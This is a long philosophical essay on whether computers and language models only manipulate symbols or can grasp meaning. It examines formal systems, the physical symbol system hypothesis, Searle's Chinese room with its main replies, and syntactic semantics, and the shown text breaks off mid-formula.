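# Whether AI systems can operate with meaning or only manipulate symbols, and what follows for general intelligence

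## What is the difference between manipulating symbols and operating with meaning?

A digital computer transforms patterns according to rules. People read many of these patterns as words, numbers or statements about the world, but the rules work on the patterns alone. Philosophers of mind and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long debated whether such a machine can grasp what its symbols mean or can only rearrange them. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that it cannot grasp meaning, using the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for characters he cannot read. Language models, which learn to write fluent text by training on enormous amounts of it, have renewed interest in the question. The question also bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to handle the wide range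 of cognitive tasks that people can. Some researchers hold that a system that cannot grasp meaning could never reach AGI, while others think that grasping meaning makes no difference to what a system can do.

### Formal systems and what an interpretation adds

*Semantic engines*, by the philosopher John Haugeland (1981), compares a formal system to a game. To define a formal system, you specify the tokens (the pieces or marks), the starting position, and the moves that the rules allow from any position. Nothing else matters, so peg solitaire is still the same game if you play it with marbles, or with helicopters on a large enough board.

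School algebra fits this description too. Under one rule, if one side of an equation consists of a letter, a plus sign and the same letter again, you may replace it with the digit 2 followed by that letter. The rule turns "x + x = 24" into "2x = 24". A child who had never heard of numbers could apply it because, as Riva, Mantovani and colleagues (2024) point out about the same example in *Psychomatics*, it requires only recognising the shapes of the marks.

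An interpretation assigns a meaning to each token. Suppose "x" stands for the number of eggs in a box, "+" for addition, and a digit in front of a letter for multiplication. Then "x + x" stands for the eggs in two boxes and "2x" for twice the eggs in one, which are equal however many eggs a box holds. Replacing "x + x" with "2x" in a true equation therefore gives another true equation. Haugeland calls such rules truth-preserving because they never lead from truths to a falsehood, which is why his motto for systems that follow them is "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself".

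Whether a rule preserves truth depends on both the rule and how its symbols are interpreted. Suppose "+" stands for multiplication and nothing else changes. If x is 3, "x + x" is 9 but "2x" is 6, so replacing "x + x" with "2x" can turn a true statement into a false one. If we also read a digit before a letter as a power, "2x" means x squared and the rule preserves truth again. The marks and the rule are unchanged, and nothing in them determines whether "2x" refers to eggs in boxes or to the square of a number.

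Haugeland gives the larger example of a machine that prints lines such as "=5=1÷" using fifteen tokens. Even if we only reshuffle the tokens' familiar meanings, there are over a trillion ways to read the output. Under one reading, this line means 9 ÷ 9 = 8, and the other lines are also false. Under another, it means 1 + 1 = 2, and all the other sample lines are true. He argues that a reading like the second is too rare to be arbitrary, since it lets people learn about numbers from the printout and predict the printout from what they know about numbers. The small rule for "x + x" allows at least two good readings, and how far a richer system would narrow the choice is disputed.

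### Syntax, semantics and aboutness

Syntax is the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining and changing them, stated without mentioning what the symbols stand for. Semantics concerns what symbols mean: what they refer to, and what makes the sentences built from them true or false. Reference is the relation between a word, or a state inside a system, and the thing in the world it picks out. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives "the sun" and "the man on the left" as examples of referring expressions.

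Philosophers use the word intentionality for the more general property of being about something, which has no special connection with intending to do things. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) write in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Aboutness is unlike most relations. A child can have beliefs about Santa Claus, who does not exist, but nobody can sit next to him. And if Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is. These differences have made it hard to explain aboutness as just another physical relation between things.

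The ink marks in a printed sentence about Napoleon's exile are about Napoleon because people who know of him use such marks to write about him. The marks have derived meaning, which is meaning that something has only because someone interprets it. Original meaning is meaning that a state has in its own right, and many philosophers think that human thoughts have it.

A pocket calculator, unlike a book, manipulates its symbols. When someone enters 7 × 8, it displays 56, because engineers arranged its circuits so that their responses to voltages follow the rules of arithmetic. On the usual view, though, the lit segments stand for fifty-six only because people built the device for arithmetic and read it that way, so its meaning is as derived as the book's.

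Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the point with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine enters an internal state that its owners treat as "quarter received". If a metal slug of the right size produces the same state, they call that a mistake. If the machine is moved to Panama, the quarter-balboa, which is struck from the same stock as the American quarter, also produces that state. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the people around it now want it to accept balboas, so accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake.

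The idea that no artefact could ever have more than derived meaning is persuasive but "not really an argument", according to Dennett and Haugeland. The approach they find most promising denies that even human mental states have original meaning. If that approach is right, a lack of original meaning cannot be what separates machines from people.

### What early AI claimed for its symbols

The founders of AI did consider meaning, though critics sometimes write as if they had overlooked it. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), by two of those founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, describes the history of their field as a gradual return to meaning. Formal logic first progressed by treating mathematics as a game with meaningless tokens. Turing's theoretical machines of the 1930s made such games automatic, but their data were still strings of zeroes and ones. This changed in 1956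 with list processing, a style of programming in which an item on a list can be the address of another list. Colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data, and were puzzled to hear that there were only symbols leading to further symbols. Newell and Simon saw the address as a working model of how a symbol can stand for something else.

They generalised it into a physical symbol system, a machine that contains physical patterns (symbols), structures built out of them (expressions), and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. The machine exists in a wider world of objects. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Newell and Simon use "interpretation" differently from Haugeland. For them, a system interprets an expression when the expression designates a process and the system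 carries out that process, as a computer does with an instruction.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They presented this as an empirical claim, like the doctrine that all organisms consist of cells, and acknowledged that it could be false.

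In 1980 Newell gave a sharper definition of designation, which Augusto (2021) quotes and explains in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*. X designates Y for a process if what the process does when given X depends on Y. Y may be in the machine's memory or in the outside world. Suppose a scanner counts twelve crates on a warehouse shelf and writes "12" in a file. An ordering program later reads the file and buys more crates because the number is below twenty. What the program does depends, through the file, on how many crates were on the shelf, so the entry designates the stock for that program.

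Newell meant this to be meaning in the full sense. Port's *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition* quotes Newell's hypothesis that the symbols in such systems are "the same symbols that we humans have and use every day". So anyone who says that symbolic AI involves only syntax is rejecting an explicit claim, and needs to show what is wrong with it.

One weakness of the definition is that even a very simple system can have designation. The drinks machine has it, because what the machine does after entering its internal state depends on the coin. The definition also does not settle whether that state designates quarters, balboas or anything of the right size and weight. Newell and Simon required much more of a full symbol system, such as the ability to build and modify any expression and to hold an essentially unlimited number of them. But those requirements concern what the system can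 do with its expressions, and they do not strengthen the connection between an expression and its object.

Another objection is that the word "symbol" has two senses. Dahlbäck's *A Symbol Is Not A Symbol* contrasts Newell's usage with that of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that the user of a symbol must be able to tell it apart from what it symbolises. A reader can tell the word "crate" apart from a crate, but nothing in the ordering program distinguishes the entry "12" from what it stands for.

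### How a language model works

Newell and Simon had in mind programs whose symbols and rules a person could write down. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by numerical weights. Engineers train the network to predict the next piece of text.

When a language model receives the input "The capital of France is", software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. These numbers are as arbitrary as the shapes of letters. The software then looks up each token's vector, a long list of numbers, in a table. Training sets the values in this table, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors.

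The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step known as attention compares the vector at each position with those at earlier positions, gives each of them a weight, and adds in a mixture according to the weights. In this way the vector at "is" can take up information from "capital" and "France". Further arithmetic then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score z for every token in its list, and the scores into probabilities:

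p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A token with a high score, such as "Paris", gets a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation to get the next one.

The weights start random, and nobody writes in rules about capitals or "x + x". During training, the model computes probabilities for each next token in a stretch of real text, and an algorithm adjusts every weight to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then usually train the model further on human feedback and on tasks such as programming.

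Whether a language model manipulates symbols depends partly on the level of description. Haugeland stresses that a single physical object can be many different machines at once. The hardware that runs a language model is a digital chip, and at that level it is a formal system in the strictest sense. At the level of text, the model takes in symbols and produces symbols. In between, it computes with vectors, which are much less like the pieces in a game. A vector can lie anywhere between two others, whereas a peg is either in its hole or not, and a small shift in a vector may change the output probabilities only slightly.

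Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that neural networks now show abilities researchers once treated as signs of symbol processing, such as recombining familiar parts and producing new structures. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure absent from its training data. Griffiths and colleagues also liken attention to the memory addressing of symbolic computers, because information at one position can direct the model to another. This is close to the list address from which Newell and Simon drew their idea of designation. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether such networks implement a symbol system or do something different in kind, but they expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

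Whether a language model's vectors count as symbols matters less to the question of meaning than one might expect. You could write out every multiplication in the model without mentioning France, so the computation is syntactic in that sense either way, and a critic who objects that the model only manipulates symbols can make the same objection about vectors. The obvious reply is that you could also write out every electrical event in a person's brain without mentioning France.

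### Four questions that are easy to confuse

When people argue about whether an AI system "really understands", they may have any of these in mind:

- Do its outputs mean anything?
- Do its internal states represent anything?
- Is there a subject that understands?
- Is the system generally intelligent?

The answers can differ for the same object. The sentences in a book about Napoleon mean something, if only derivatively, but the book has no internal states that it uses to keep track of him. A calculator does have states of roughly that kind. After someone presses 7, a pattern in its memory depends on which key was pressed, and later steps use the pattern because of that dependence. This is designation by Newell's definition and representation by a generous standard, but hardly anyone would say that the calculator understands arithmetic. When a language model produces "Paris is the capital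 of France", the output is a true English sentence, but that does not settle whether anything inside the model stands for Paris. Finding such a state would not settle whether the model understands the sentence.

Searle's Chinese room is about whether a subject understands Chinese, given that its written answers are good Chinese. The grounding problem is how symbols connect to anything other than more symbols, and it bears most directly on a system's internal states.

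Newell and Simon define general intelligence as behaviour that suits a system's ends and the demands of its environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. Their definition does not mention understanding, so someone who thinks that AI needs more than formal symbols might be making either of two claims that Haugeland distinguishes. The "hollow shell" claim is that a machine that only manipulates formal symbols could act exactly as if it understood and still understand nothing, because it lacks some further ingredient such as consciousness. The "poor substitute" claim is that such a machine will never even act as if it understood. Haugeland compares the first claim to saying that a drink made from coal tar would not be wine whatever it tasted like, and the second to saying that nobody will ever get it to taste like wine.

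Better performance by AI systems is direct evidence against the poor substitute claim. It cannot refute the hollow shell claim, which allows for such performance, unless there is reason to think that what the systems supposedly lack would affect their behaviour.

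## Does the Chinese room show that no program can understand language?

The Chinese room is an argument for the hollow shell claim. Searle grants that a program might one day answer questions in Chinese as well as any native speaker, but argues that running it would produce no understanding of Chinese.

### The burned hamburger and the locked room

Searle's example in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will answer that he didn't. If the story instead says that he was pleased with the hamburger and left a large tip, readers will answer that he did. Schank's program could give the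 same answers because it had a "script", a data structure describing what usually happens in restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the stories, and that the program explained how people understand them. Searle called this view strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle tests a theory of mind by imagining that his own mind works as the theory describes. Here he imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are only squiggles to him. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. The rules identify characters purely by shape. A third batch comes with more English rules, for handing back certain characters in response. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch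 a "script", the second a "story", the third "questions", the characters he hands back "answers", and the English rules a "program".

The same people also give him English stories and ask him about them in English. With practice and better rules, his Chinese answers become as good as his English ones, and nobody outside the room can tell either from a native speaker's. Yet he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. In the Chinese case he does what Schank's computer does, and the computer has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either. On whether the program explains human understanding, Searle argues only that nobody has given a reason to think that understanding English is manipulating symbols. He does not claim to have shown that it isn't.

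Critics objected that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, since he understood English well, French less well and German even less. But he held that neither he nor the computer understood any Chinese at all, and his argument needed only clear cases.

Others had imagined people as parts of a computer before Searle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing wrote in 1948 about a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow without knowing the game. In a Soviet short story from 1961, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In Searle's version, a single operator runs the whole program and can tell us whether he understands Chinese, and much of the later dispute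 is about how much his answer proves.

### Two versions of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the narrow argument, which stays close to the story, into roughly this form:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

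According to the first premise, strong AI holds that the right program is enough for understanding, whatever runs it, so a single system that runs the program without understanding would refute the view. In 2002, Herbert Simon and Eisenstadt accepted that Searle had refuted what they called logical strong AI, the view that any program that passes as human in conversation must understand. They denied that he had refuted empirical strong AI, the view that it is possible to program a computer that meets our ordinary criteria for understanding.

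Searle later put the argument in a more general form. In Searle (1990), *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, it starts from three axioms:

1. Programs are formal, which is to say syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.

It follows that running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor is enough to produce one. The Chinese room is now used only to support the third axiom.

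Searle uses "semantics" to mean original meaning. Some early critics pointed out that the characters in the room are meaningful because they are Chinese, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Searle replied that the characters have meaning only for the Chinese speakers outside. So anyone who, like Dennett, denies that even human thoughts have original meaning must reject the second axiom as Searle intends it.

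With a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, Searle infers that anything else that causes a mind needs causal powers at least equal to a brain's, much as an electric motor must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast. This conclusion is compatible with thinking machines. Searle said that brains are themselves machines that think, and he regarded it as an open question whether someone could build a thinking machine from silicon. The conclusion is also compatible with a thinking computer, since a brain counts as a computer under some descriptions. But he denies that anything thinks just because it runs a certain program.

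The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's axioms in 1996. In his version, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to draw a conclusion about baking from a fact about the written recipe. Similarly, a program that isn't running does nothing, but a running program is a physical process with effects. Searle can answer that the man in the Chinese room is running the program and that it still produces no understanding. That answer depends entirely on the thought experiment, so the axioms can't support Searle's conclusion if the thought experiment fails.

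### The systems reply and the memorised rulebook

The most common objection, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese. The man is only one component, like a computer's central processor. The system also includes the rulebook, the stores of characters and the scratch paper. On this view the second premise is true of the man but irrelevant, because the whole system, not the man, runs the program.

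Searle answered with a version of the thought experiment that has no room. The man memorises the rules and the characters, does every calculation in his head and works outdoors, so the whole system is inside him. He still understands no Chinese, so, Searle argues, neither does the system, which is just a part of him. Searle also found it hard to believe that a man who does not understand Chinese could, together with bits of paper, form something that does.

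The memorised version relies on the principle that if a person does not understand something, no part of that person does. The philosopher Jack Copeland gave a counterexample in 2002: modules in our brains may solve the tensor equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most people who can catch one could not solve such equations. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy compared the case to Jekyll and Hyde, with the man as Hyde and the process he carries out in his head as Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy claims that the process does, provided it meets certain other conditions for understanding.

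Searle anticipated a version of this objection. He supposed that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what Hyde knows about the characters. The question is whether Jekyll knows more, and Searle has not argued that he doesn't.

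Searle has a better point about the burden of proof. He asks what reason there is, apart from the good answers, to believe that a subsystem understands Chinese. If inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since it processes information at some level of description. McCarthy answered a similar complaint about thermostats by arguing that we should ascribe beliefs only to systems about which someone's knowledge is best expressed that way. A child who hears that a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot" has learned something useful. By that standard, we probably shouldn't ascribe beliefs to stomachs, because doing so doesn't help anyone predict digestion. But Searle was asking whether the thermostat literally has beliefs, and it could be useful to describe it that way even if it has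 none.

The systems reply does not prove that the room understands Chinese, but it does not need to. Searle set out to show that a program *cannot* be enough for understanding, so he has to rule out that the whole system understands Chinese. The fact that the man does not understand it is not enough to rule that out.

### Virtual minds

A related reply changes what strong AI claims. It holds that the running program creates a separate mind, and that this mind understands Chinese, rather than the man or the man together with his equipment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested this reply in 1980, and David Cole, Tim Maudlin and Chalmers later defended versions of it. Similarly, a games console can run one character who speaks only Chinese and another who speaks only English, and it would be odd to attribute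 either character's inability to speak the other language to the console.

This rejects the first premise. A defender of strong AI can say that running the program creates understanding without saying that whatever runs the program understands. On that view, we would expect the man not to understand Chinese.

Cole supported the reply by imagining a longer conversation with the room. Schank's program handled a few questions about restaurants, but Searle's argument is meant to cover programs that can talk about anything. Someone could therefore ask the room, in Chinese, how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. The answers would not give Searle's height, breakfast or opinions, and nothing about him except his diligence would affect them. The program might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories and beliefs, and each speaker might deny knowing the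 other's language. No single mind could have both sets of traits, so they could not both belong to Searle. Cole concluded that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than the operator.

The physicist Roger Penrose found this very implausible. He imagined the entire population of India carrying out the program, and could not believe that their work would produce a disembodied understanding without any worker being aware of it. Cole had already offered a thought experiment against this intuition, in which each of your neurons is conscious and knows only about its own chemistry. The neurons would wrongly find it just as implausible that together they produce someone who understands English.

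The virtual mind reply seems to deserve more than Penrose's incredulity, because Searle's evidence that the room contains no understanding of Chinese is that *he* would not understand Chinese. This is good evidence about him but very little evidence about any other mind the process might create. Maudlin concluded that Searle had done nothing to exclude separate minds existing at the same time. The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that a thing does not come to understand a language merely by executing a program for it. This counts against the view that the processor chip understands, which few people hold.

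### Simulating the brain, and replacing it

Some critics accept Searle's conclusion about the original case but propose a different machine. The robot reply adds cameras and limbs to connect the program to the world. The brain simulator reply, which Searle associated with Berkeley and MIT, instead replaces the program's facts about restaurants with a synapse-by-synapse simulation of the neuron firings in a Chinese speaker reading the story. Its defenders ask why the speaker would understand the story if this machine does not. They accept Searle's argument against programs like Schank's and deny the second premise only for a program that works as a brain does.

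Searle thought this an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, since the view's appeal was that one could study the mind without studying the brain. He then replaced the rulebook with a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse. The man turns valves, and after all the right turns the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation captures the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

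This example is weaker than the first because no one can report whether the pipes understand, whereas the man in the original room could report that he understood nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Searle has to rely here on the feeling that waterworks do not understand. Leibniz relied on a similar feeling three centuries ago when he imagined enlarging a thinking machine to the size of a mill, walking inside and finding only parts that push one another. Walking through an enlarged brain would not reveal understanding either.

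Copeland also found a logical error. Searle argues that because the man simulates a network of neurons and does not understand Chinese, the network does not understand it either. But Searle also insists, rightly, that a simulation need not have every property of the thing it simulates. The network could therefore have an understanding of Chinese that the man simulating it lacks, so his lack of understanding does not show that the network lacks it too.

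The rainstorm comparison also assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Some things can be done with different materials, as when an artificial heart pumps blood or a person walks on artificial legs. Chalmers proposed that a simulation of something is the real thing whenever being that kind of thing depends only on how the parts are organised. Rain fails this test because it has to be water. Searle believes that understanding, like rain, photosynthesis and lactation, depends on more than organisation, but the water pipes example does not show that it does.

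In 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised another objection to Searle. He imagined your brain cells being replaced one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the cells did. On Searle's view, he wrote, you would probably go on speaking just as you do now but would eventually stop meaning anything by it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines the Chinese room with the gradual replacement of a brain's neurons. A disease causes one of Otto's neurons to fail, and surgeons install an artificial one. Without Otto or the surgeons knowing, Searle controls it by radio from his room. When the neuron receives a signal, a light comes on, Searle works valves and switches as the program directs, and the neuron releases the right chemicals, so the rest of Otto's nervous system carries on as before. The disease spreads until Searle is operating every neuron. Does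 Otto notice anything, and if so, when?

If Otto's behaviour never changes, he will go on insisting that he understands English. Searle must hold that Otto's words lose their meaning anyway, either gradually or when one particular neuron is replaced. This view is consistent, since anyone who believes that understanding depends on the chemistry of neurons should expect it to disappear with them. But it commits Searle to a loss that no conversation with Otto could reveal, and that perhaps Otto himself could not detect. Whether Otto would also lose his conscious experience is a separate question, which matters for Searle because he later tied meaning to consciousness.

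### How do you know that other people understand?

According to the other minds reply, we judge that other people understand Chinese by how they behave, so consistency requires us to say the same of a computer that behaves the same way. This challenges our confidence in the second premise. By the standards we apply to everyone else, the room understands Chinese, and anyone who denies this needs a reason for setting those standards aside.

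Searle replied that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, which is separate from how we find out whether they do. He argued that understanding cannot consist of the computation and its output, since both can occur without it. He agreed that we could not resist attributing thoughts to a robot that behaved like a human being, until we discovered that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

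That answer works only if the Chinese room is a case of computation without understanding. If the operator's ignorance leaves open whether some other mind in the room understands Chinese, no such case has been established, and the room's excellent answers again count as evidence of understanding. They are not proof, since a recording can give excellent answers too. Searle allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. If Martians arrived and spoke good English, it would seem rash to suspend judgement about whether they understood it until someone had dissected one.

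The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an argument from evolution. Natural selection acts on what organisms do. If creatures that only process information could behave exactly like creatures that understand, understanding would give no advantage, and it would be hard to explain why it evolved. This is a problem for Searle, but I don't think it refutes him, because understanding could be how brains produce the useful behaviour, even if another mechanism would have worked as well.

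### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, but they attacked his third axiom. To show how little the thought experiment supports it, they constructed a parallel argument against James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An objector could argue that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces do not amount to luminance and are not enough to produce it. Electricity and magnetism would therefore not be enough for light. In support, the objector describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, he is making electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black.

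The conclusion is false. We now know that the room stays dark because the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce waves that a human eye can detect. In the 1860s Maxwell could only have replied that the third axiom assumed what it was supposed to prove, that the dark room showed nothing about the nature of light, and that more research was needed to settle the question. Churchland and Churchland think defenders of classical AI should reply to Searle in the same way. They say his third axiom already contains 90 percent of his conclusion, and that our inability to imagine how symbol manipulation could produce meaning may reflect only our ignorance of what meaning is.

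Searle denied that the cases are alike. He argued that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists could investigate, but zeroes and ones only cause the next step of the program, so there is nothing left to discover about them. A computer also gives off heat, and his argument doesn't rule out that it gives off consciousness too. But that would be due to the hardware, which strong AI treats as irrelevant. Searle also called the third axiom a logical truth. The man in the room can decide that the characters stand for chess moves, someone at the window can take them for stock-market predictions, and Searle saw no limit to such readings. That claim needs more support than he gave it, because, as Haugeland showed, readings that make sense of everything a system produces are rare.

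Searle offers a choice between the program as an abstract pattern, which causes nothing, and the physics of a particular machine. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, choose neither. They hold that what matters is a pattern of causes and effects that a program can set up in a machine and that many materials could support. Such a pattern is physical and, unlike the abstract program, has effects. The luminous room shows only that we cannot judge from a slow example that is hard to observe whether such a pattern would produce meaning. Searle does not need the Chinese room if his third axiom is a logical truth, and the thought experiment is not enough to establish the axiom otherwise.

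### From Schank's rules to trained networks

Schank's team wrote its restaurant script by hand, whereas nobody writes the weights of a language model. Searle did not think such differences could matter, since his argument was about "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena", and by 1990 he was explicitly applying it to neural networks. He pointed out that a serial computer can carry out any computation that a parallel network can, and that most networks of the time were programs running on ordinary computers. For those who wanted a parallel example, he imagined a Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of a node or a connection. Together they produce answers in good Chinese, though none of them understands the language.

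Churchland and Churchland replied that no neuron in their brains understands English either. With one person for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons and a child to run along each connection, a fair simulation of the brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands would expect such a simulation to think. They also argued that the Chinese room argument does not apply to neural networks, because these transform vectors rather than manipulate symbols by rules.

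Searle has the better case on this last point. A network's arithmetic is a set of rules that a person could follow with pencil and paper. For a language model with 100 billion weights, a man who did one multiplication or addition every second, without sleep, would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token, and he would not understand the text at the end. The second premise therefore holds for language models as it did for Schank's program. But the systems and virtual mind replies apply equally well to language models, and it is even less surprising that the man does not understand the text when each token takes him 6,000 years of arithmetic.

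Several recent works apply the argument to neural networks with little change. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) raises it about a network that appears to have discovered a critical temperature in physical data. The man in the room follows explicit rules and the network relies on learned weights, but on this account neither understands what it is doing. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) attributes the problem to a lack of grounding, because a language model's knowledge comes from outside and not from its own experience. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also traces worries about grounding and about learning from text alone to the Chinese room. It objects to Searle's use of Chinese, which has 1.3 billion native speakers, as the example of an unintelligible language, but the argument works with any language the operator cannot read.

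These worries about grounding are narrower than Searle's claim. They concern how developers build and train current systems, and better training or a body could in principle remove them. Similarly, *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that human brains have cells that encode particular concepts, and that language models with current architectures and training cannot tie words to definite concepts in that way. Searle's argument is supposed to cover every possible program, whatever its training or the equipment it controls. So his argument could fail even if all of these narrower claims were true.

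*Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, an essay in the newsletter Nonzero, declares the Chinese room argument dead, on the grounds that training gives a language model a map of meanings. A simple map of this kind could chart animals by deadliness and speed, with "rattlesnake" at (8, 3) and "tiger" at (10, 10). A language model's vectors form such a map in thousands of dimensions, with "shoe" close to "boot" and far from "tree", and the model uses it to produce its answers. The man in the room has no such map, and according to the essay, neither do his manuals.

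But the manuals could contain such a map too. Searle allowed any formal rules, and even Schank's script recorded facts about restaurants. The man could look up "(8, 3)" and multiply it by something without learning that it had to do with snakes. Still, the map gives the systems reply some support. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who say the whole room understands cannot say where in it the understanding is, or how to measure it. With a trained network, they can at least point to internal states that differ for snakes and tigers, and researchers can test whether the model's answers depend on those states.

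Another question is what sort of rulebook could produce the room's answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes Searle's man to be using a look-up table, which simply pairs each input with a stored output, and asks whether language models work that way too. This can't be ruled out in advance, because large networks can memorise huge amounts of random data. Searle's own description allows more than a look-up table, since his man relates the questions to a story and the story to a script. A finite table would also fail in unlimited conversation. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* points out, a Chinese speaker could ask the room to multiply any two numbers. The book would need a general method, such as rules for repeated addition and for carrying digits.

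This makes the room less like a store of ready-made answers, which may weaken the intuition that nothing in it could understand. But the man can carry digits in a sum without knowing that they are digits, so evidence that a language model uses general methods does not refute the second premise. Searle's conclusion has to hold for every program, so evidence that one model only looks things up would not establish it either.

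In 2001 Robert Damper could still dismiss the Chinese room thought experiment because a program that passed for a Chinese speaker was science fiction, but that objection no longer holds. Asking programs whether they understand language doesn't settle the question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words, then, when asked about Searle, said that his argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Human writers have defended both positions at length, so a model trained on their text could produce either answer whether or not it understood anything.

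Training raises a problem for one part of Searle's account. He held that whatever meaning a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. Schank's programmers knew what each item in the restaurant script stood for because they had put it there. The engineers who train a language model don't choose which internal state will stand for Paris, and researchers have to look for such a state and may misidentify it. Its meaning can't come from the engineers' intentions, because they had none about that state, though it could still come from the people who wrote the training text or those who read the output.

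## Can formal structure by itself give symbols meaning?

Searle's third axiom is that syntax is not enough to produce semantics. The axiom is false if a symbol's meaning consists of its relations to other symbols, because a machine's symbols can have all of those relations if it follows the right rules. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists defend theories of this kind. The main difficulty for these theories is that the same pattern of relations can fit many different subject matters.

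### Putting symbols and their interpretations in one system

Rapaport (2002), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, defends a theory he calls syntactic semantics. On the usual view, semantics relates two separate domains, the symbols and what they stand for. Rapaport first merges the two. Suppose a program contains the word "crate" and a record of what crates look like and what people use them for. The link from the word to the record interprets the word. But the word and the record are both data in one machine, so the link is a relation among the machine's own symbols, and the program can follow it by manipulating symbols.

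Rapaport thinks brains work in the same way. When you recognise a crate by sight, the input from your senses and your concept of a crate are both patterns of firing neurons. You connect the two patterns without ever comparing the concept with the crate itself.

A system can use the record to understand the word only if it already understands the record, and if that takes further records, the regress never ends. Rapaport stops it with a domain that the system understands simply by knowing how to work with it, as a pupil may understand algebra by becoming fluent in rules such as rewriting "x + x" as "2x". Finally, he says that a theory of thinking needs only this internal point of view, and that how the internal symbols correspond to things outside is a separate question.

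Ellerman (1995), in *The Semantics Differentiation of Minds and Machines*, objects that programming semantics into a computer formalises the relation between symbols and things without reproducing it. The comparison is with logic, where the sentence "Rex is a dog" is true in a model if the object assigned to "Rex" belongs to the set assigned to "dog". Logicians can express that relation between sentence and model as a formula of set theory and prove things about it by formal rules. But the formula is itself a string of symbols, and it is about sentences and models only under an interpretation, so formalising the relation does not reduce truth in a model to the shapes of symbols.

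He also describes a simple machine that adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s. If a row of n + 1 marks stands for the number n, the machine computes n + 1. Now let f be any rule that shuffles the numbers, and let the same row stand for f(n) instead. The machine then computes

g(n) = f(f⁻¹(n) + 1)

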